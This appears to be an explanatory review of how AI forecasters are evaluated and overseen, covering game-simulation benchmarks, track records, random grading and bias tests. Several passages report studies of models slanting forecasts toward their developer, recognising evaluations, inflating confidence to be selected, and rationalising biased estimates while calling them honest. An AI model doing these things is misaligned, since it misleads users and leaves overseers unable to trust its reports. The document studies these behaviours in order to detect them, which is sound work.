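Replays can also supply a known probability for a single event, which the real world never does. If a computer plays on from the same turn 1,000 times with different random numbers, and a city falls in 700 of the games, the chance of its fall is 70%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. A tester could then say that a single forecast of 40% was wrong. Lee and colleagues score each question against only one continuation of the game and leave scoring against frequencies to future work.

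The game was difficult for most models. The best of the nine models that Lee and colleagues compared most closely had a Brier score of 0.220 on yes-or-no questions, and the worst had 0.313, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the report itself, so they had interpreted the current state of the game correctly.

Simulated worlds also quickly produce rare events and sudden reversals. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used them in *Is Capability a Liability?* to find a failure that yes-or-no questions had not revealed. They asked 28 models for full ranges of possible values and compared the scores with the models' general ability. More capable models gave better ranges 30 turns ahead (correlation 0.67) but worse ones 210 turns ahead (correlation −0.42). The more capable models still did better on yes-or-no questions 210 turns ahead.

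The more capable models detected accelerating growth and extended it further, so the top of their forecast range was far too high when a war or a collapse ended the growth. Merrill and colleagues confirmed this with simulated epidemics, where growth accelerates before it reverses, and found no such effect when growth was steady before a crash.

The same failure appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, though the researchers had chosen those cases because the trend broke. Measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962 is a better test because they used every suitable season. The correlation there was −0.41 at 20 weeks, with a 95% range from −0.69 to −0.03. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

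*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Freeciv, and tests whether models that forecast well understand the world behind the forecasts. The game records facts that players cannot see, such as how aggressive each civilization is, so the researchers can check a model's estimates of them. They can also check how well the model predicts the effect of a change to the game. Models that made good ordinary forecasts were not reliably good at either task.

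When scored on predicting the size of such effects, a model that predicted no change would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. Nine of the 11 models scored below −0.3. They changed their forecasts as much after meaningless edits as after real ones. Lee and colleagues got more encouraging results with two simpler changes. All nine of their models came closer to the outcome of the altered game when told about the change.

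It is uncertain how far any of this applies outside the game. Lee and colleagues found that models' scores in Freeciv correlated at 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but 0.17 at 150 turns. General ability may explain much of the correlation, although Li and colleagues report that their overall score tracks real forecasting rankings more closely than a general index of ability does. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues caution that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. The game's rules also limit what can happen in it, so even a perfect record there would not show how a forecaster handles events nobody has thought of.

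## Using a track record to oversee an AI forecaster

Consistency checks, panels and simulations can expose some bad forecasts early, but they cannot show that a forecast about a distant event is right. Someone who must act on an AI system's forecast before anyone knows the outcome usually falls back on the system's record. The argument from that record has three steps:

1. The system scored well on settled questions.
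2. The open question is like those questions, and the system treats it the same way.
3. Therefore the system's forecast on the open question deserves similar trust.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an AI system could earn trust through a strong record at forecasting and at hard problems whose answers people can check later, and that this trust "could even generalise" to controversial subjects that are harder to check. This depends on whether the open questions resemble the settled ones and whether the system answers both in the same way.

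### What AI adds to the argument

People trust weather services because of their track records, but an AI system can build a record much faster than a person can. In the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Alexander estimates that a human superforecasting team would take several weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 each, 1,000 AI forecasts would cost $8,000. Forecasts still can't be scored until their outcomes are known, but a system can answer enough short-term questions in a season to build a record that would take one person years.

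An evaluator can also ask an AI system the same question many times, changing one detail each time. Unlike a human forecaster, who would notice the repetition, a fresh copy of the system has no memory of the earlier versions.

A track record helps people oversee an AI forecaster only if outsiders can verify it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat this as a condition for trusting a forecasting agent at all. Alexander reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if the story is true, it doesn't give outsiders a complete, dated list of forecasts to check.

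### Honest errors on unfamiliar questions

The questions that settle soon enough to enter a track record are mostly short-term, of common kinds, and well covered by news or data. People often want advice on questions with none of these features, and a system may answer those much worse even when it honestly reports its best forecasts.

Skill varies widely even among settled questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving language models recent news improved their forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumors or the latest events, or strayed from the question's definitions.

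Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tested several forecasting programs on 1,077 ForecastBench questions from October 2025. One of the best had an average Brier score of 0.185. It scored 0.017 on Polymarket questions, which came with a market price, but 0.249 on share prices, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The average score would have badly misled anyone using the program to forecast share prices.

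Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI forecaster can also score well by copying published human forecasts. It cannot do this when a ministry asks a question that nobody else has forecast.

An AI forecaster can also show a bias on novel questions that doesn't appear on familiar ones. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models, and all of them correctly reported the base rate when the text stated it. When the models had to work out a probability themselves, 14 were too optimistic and two too pessimistic. A track record made up of questions with easily found base rates could therefore look unbiased even if the system's own judgment is biased.

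### Accurate where someone checks, slanted elsewhere

Even if the open question closely resembles the settled ones, the system may treat it differently. If it can tell which answers people will grade, it could answer those accurately and slant the rest. The theorems on testing experts concern forecasters who pass the tests without knowledge, whereas this system would have the knowledge and withhold it.

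Some evidence suggests that models can tell when someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all the models it covers internally distinguish evaluation from ordinary use. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can make a model look better or worse than it is, since the model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

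There is also evidence that models slant forecasts. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely it was that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such preference, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In a second test, the company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet, and the question was whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Two Claude models still gave answers more favorable to Anthropic, and their reasoning mostly did not mention it.

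In another of these tests, telling the models that they were being evaluated reduced the bias on average, which is the pattern an overseer should worry about. But the biases were often small, the researchers designed the tasks to reveal them, and nothing suggests that the models were protecting a forecasting record. The studies show only that current models can recognize a test and can shift an estimate without saying so, the two abilities that selective distortion would require.

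### How little a hidden distortion shows

If a system with a good track record slanted its answer on only one important decision, its record would still look good. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and distorts one. The Brier penalty on any question lies between 0 and 1, so the distortion can change the average by at most 0.001. If the system's other forecasts are all 80% or 20% and perfectly calibrated, the average has a standard error of about 0.0076 from luck alone, which is about eight times the largest possible effect of the distortion.

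The more often the system distorts its answers, the easier the distortion is to find. If it distorts a share f of its answers, and a tester grades m answers chosen at random from a large pool, the chance that the sample includes at least one distorted answer is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

| Share of answers distorted | 50 graded | 300 graded | 1,000 graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
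| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |

A tester may sample a distorted forecast without recognizing it. Suppose the system's honest forecast would be 30% but it states 10%. There is a 70% chance that the event doesn't happen, and the distorted forecast then gets a better Brier score than the honest one would have (0.01 against 0.09, where lower is better). If the event does happen, the tester sees a 10% forecast that missed, but one in ten honest 10% forecasts also misses. A single question can reveal only a very crude distortion, such as a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens.

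If an AI forecaster distorts 1% of its answers by giving 10% to events that happen 30% of the time, a tester who knew which answers were distorted would need about 25 of them to show it. A random sample would need about 2,500 graded questions to contain that many, and the tester still wouldn't know which ones they were. The practical way to find them is to guess the motive for the distortion. For example, a tester who suspects that the system favors its developer can pool the questions on which the developer has something to gain and check calibration there.

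### Grading a random sample

A system can selectively give accurate answers only if it can predict which ones people will grade. One remedy is to collect all the forecasts first and then randomly choose which ones to grade. Grading every forecast would work equally well but take longer. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured, settling 1,000 questions takes 217 hours, and settling a random 300 takes 65.

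*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a similar problem, in which students grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant also grades a few essays chosen at random. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a fixed reward for grading the others. Under a simple condition, this scheme makes careful, honest grading each student's best choice whatever the others do. It also requires fewer checks than schemes that reward students for agreeing with one another as well.

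The method needs a trusted way to grade answers, which for forecasts is usually the outcome. *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial that used a person's judgment instead. Forecasters predicted what a researcher would conclude about a set of claims after about 45 minutes' work on each. The researcher then examined a random selection, so the forecasters had reason to do their best on every claim. Using a person's judgment extends random grading to questions that no event will settle, but it also rewards forecasters for predicting the researcher's mistakes.

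Random grading also fails if the system gains more from a slanted answer than it loses in score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate when that happens. If each unit of Brier penalty costs a forecaster η, moving a forecast by d from its honest value costs ηd² on average, so the move is worthwhile when its benefit b exceeds ηd². For example, if a unit of penalty costs $100, moving a forecast by ten percentage points costs $1 on average, so any benefit above $1 makes the move worthwhile. If the tester grades only one answer in 20, each graded score has to count 20 times as much to keep the same incentive, which makes the forecaster's total reward depend much more on luck.

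Zhou and colleagues studied teams of six AI agents in which a coordinator used the two contributions whose agents reported the most confidence. Agents reported confidence 22 points higher when their instructions gave them a benefit for being chosen than when the request was neutral. Adding a Brier penalty reduced the increase to 7 points, but about half the agents that could get chosen by exaggerating still did so. Exaggeration nearly disappeared when the rules also subtracted the benefit of being chosen and the agents had a tool that calculated their payoffs. But designers can subtract only benefits they know about and can measure, which would not include a developer's commercial gain from a reassuring forecast.

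The largest gap in random testing is that it covers only the pool the questions are drawn from. An AI system can tell that nobody will grade its answer to a question about 2040 for years. Test questions may also look different from real ones, which often mention the user's plans or investments. The best pool is therefore real user questions that will settle soon.

### Comparing systems and changing the question

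A user can ask systems from several companies, because if one gives slanted answers, another may not. Alexander asked a second system, made by the company Preseen, the question about respiratory infections, and it gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster estimated 5–10%.

This agreement is reassuring only if the forecasters could have made their mistakes independently. Alexander explains that such systems are usually a leading AI model inside a program that guides its research, so two companies may be using the same model. Even different models tend to agree. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared models on 113 questions and found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while xAI's Grok 4 differed more. When they searched for the best combination of five forecasts, excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7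 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the other could take its place.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and concludes that they amount to a single oracle with some noise. That figure overstates the dependence, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. If every question had a true probability of 50%, two forecasters who each missed it by ten points in independent random directions would have errors that correlate at 0.96. All three models also gave too much probability to yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

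Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining forecasts. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining a set of COVID-19 models improved on a simple baseline by 34%, but the improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated.

An evaluator can also compare a system's answers to similar questions. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests checking whether an AI answers differently when questions differ only in what they imply about a subject on which it may mislead people, such as politics or its developer's business. Betley and colleagues did this by changing the company's name. Evaluators can run this test thousands of times without waiting for outcomes, but it finds only the biases that someone thinks to look for. If a system gave the same falsely low chance of a crash whichever company the user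 mentioned, changing the name would not reveal the bias. Consistency checks have a similar limit, since a system could slant a group of related forecasts together.

Alexander suggests letting AI systems bet against one another on prediction markets, where the biased ones would lose money. This works only for questions whose outcomes become known.

### Relying on the record only where it applies

A cautious user could trust the system only on the kinds of questions its record covers. This works only if people can sort questions into kinds and the system's skill at each kind lasts.

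Wang's results cast doubt on the second assumption. One program chose, for each source of questions, the forecasting method that had done best there in 2024. Across 16 later sets of questions, its average Brier score was 0.194, worse than the 0.184 of a program that relied mostly on how often similar changes had happened in the past. Another program chose its method by features of each question, such as how much past data there was. It scored 0.187 with rules fixed in 2024 and 0.184 when it adjusted them as new results came in. A track record therefore needs continual updating, especially when a company replaces the underlying model, because the old record covers only the old model's forecasts.

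Users can also abuse a track record by deciding, after they see a forecast, that the record doesn't cover that kind of question. Alexander asked both commercial systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, set the forecasts aside because the question probably falls outside what these systems are good at. That may well be right, since AI experts have sometimes forecast AI better than superforecasters have. But Alexander admits that it looks bad to reject the systems the first time they seriously challenged a belief. Users can guard against this by writing down, before they see a system's answers, which kinds of question they will trust it on.

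Trust can also be partial. Suppose someone's own estimate for the treaty is 20%, and they think there is an even chance that the systems' skill extends to such questions. Averaging their 20% with the systems' 1% gives about 10%, which is far from either number.

The rule's main drawback is that it excludes most of the questions people want help with. Forethought mentions one way to extend the record, which is to train capable models only on old data. A model that had read nothing written after 2000 could forecast 2025, and people could grade its forecasts immediately. However, developers would have to keep every later fact out of the training data, and a good record on those 25 years might not carry over to a period in which AI changes the world.

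### Reasons that people can examine

If a system explains its forecast, people can check the explanation before the outcome is known. FutureSearch's system gave four reasons for its 7% forecast: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable leaves little room for trials and approval, people may not keep using nasal sprays against a mild illness, and the US doesn't measure the rate of colds well enough to show that it has halved. A doctor could dispute any of these on its merits, regardless of who stated it.

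An AI forecaster's explanation is weaker evidence of how it reached its number. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Estimates from two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the causes had no influence. In one case, the good cause required an answer below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, moved to 48 million and then 41 million, and settled on 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimate as honest. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 often wrote that it was aiming for the good cause.

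Each of Claude's steps used a plausible number of spots per giraffe, so a reader checking the steps one by one might have found nothing wrong. Readers can use explanations to catch factual errors, but they are likely to miss a biased choice among defensible assumptions. Requiring the system to state its starting base rate and the source of that rate helps, because it leaves less room for adjustment.

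### What people need in order to act

Users can often act on a forecast without knowing that it is exactly right. If the shop owner should buy sandbags when the chance of a flood is above 10%, a forecast of 40% is enough reason to buy them, even if it may be 20 points too high. At a forecast of 12%, an error of three points could reverse the decision, so the forecaster's reliability matters much more.

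Sceptics doubt that probabilities are what decision makers lack. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone paid to think about the future for decision makers, argues that a good average record means little to a person making one high-stakes choice. It notes that the British prime minister's office set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. A former participant says that some of the most useful information there during the pandemic was a general explanation of what was happening, which helped officials think about their options.

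De Neufville, who is more optimistic, agrees that people need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive to explore every alternative, and de Neufville thinks AI could make such analysis available to everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, and to ask how the forecasts would change under different policies. But the conditional forecasts that decision makers most need are the hardest to score, so a track record gives the least evidence about their accuracy.

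Public trust in an AI forecaster may not depend on its track record at all. Alexander expects people to accept a forecast of "11%" more readily from a machine than from a person, because science fiction has led them to imagine AI speaking this way, and hopes that years of good forecasts could get people used to relying on AI judgment. But Alexander also notes that people already repeat false claims they could quickly check with a chatbot, and doubts that better forecasts will change this much.

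Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is warier. Superforecasters and the best AI systems both scored about 69 on ForecastBench's index at the time of writing, closer to the 50 expected from guessing than to a perfect 100. Harford is also uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems, since predictions are often attempts to shape the future. Harford adds that people who buy a forecast miss what they would learn by making one, and cites research by Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization.

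Trust can also make a record look better than it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI predicted people's choices over five rounds and showed them the results. Its method of prediction never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their choices.
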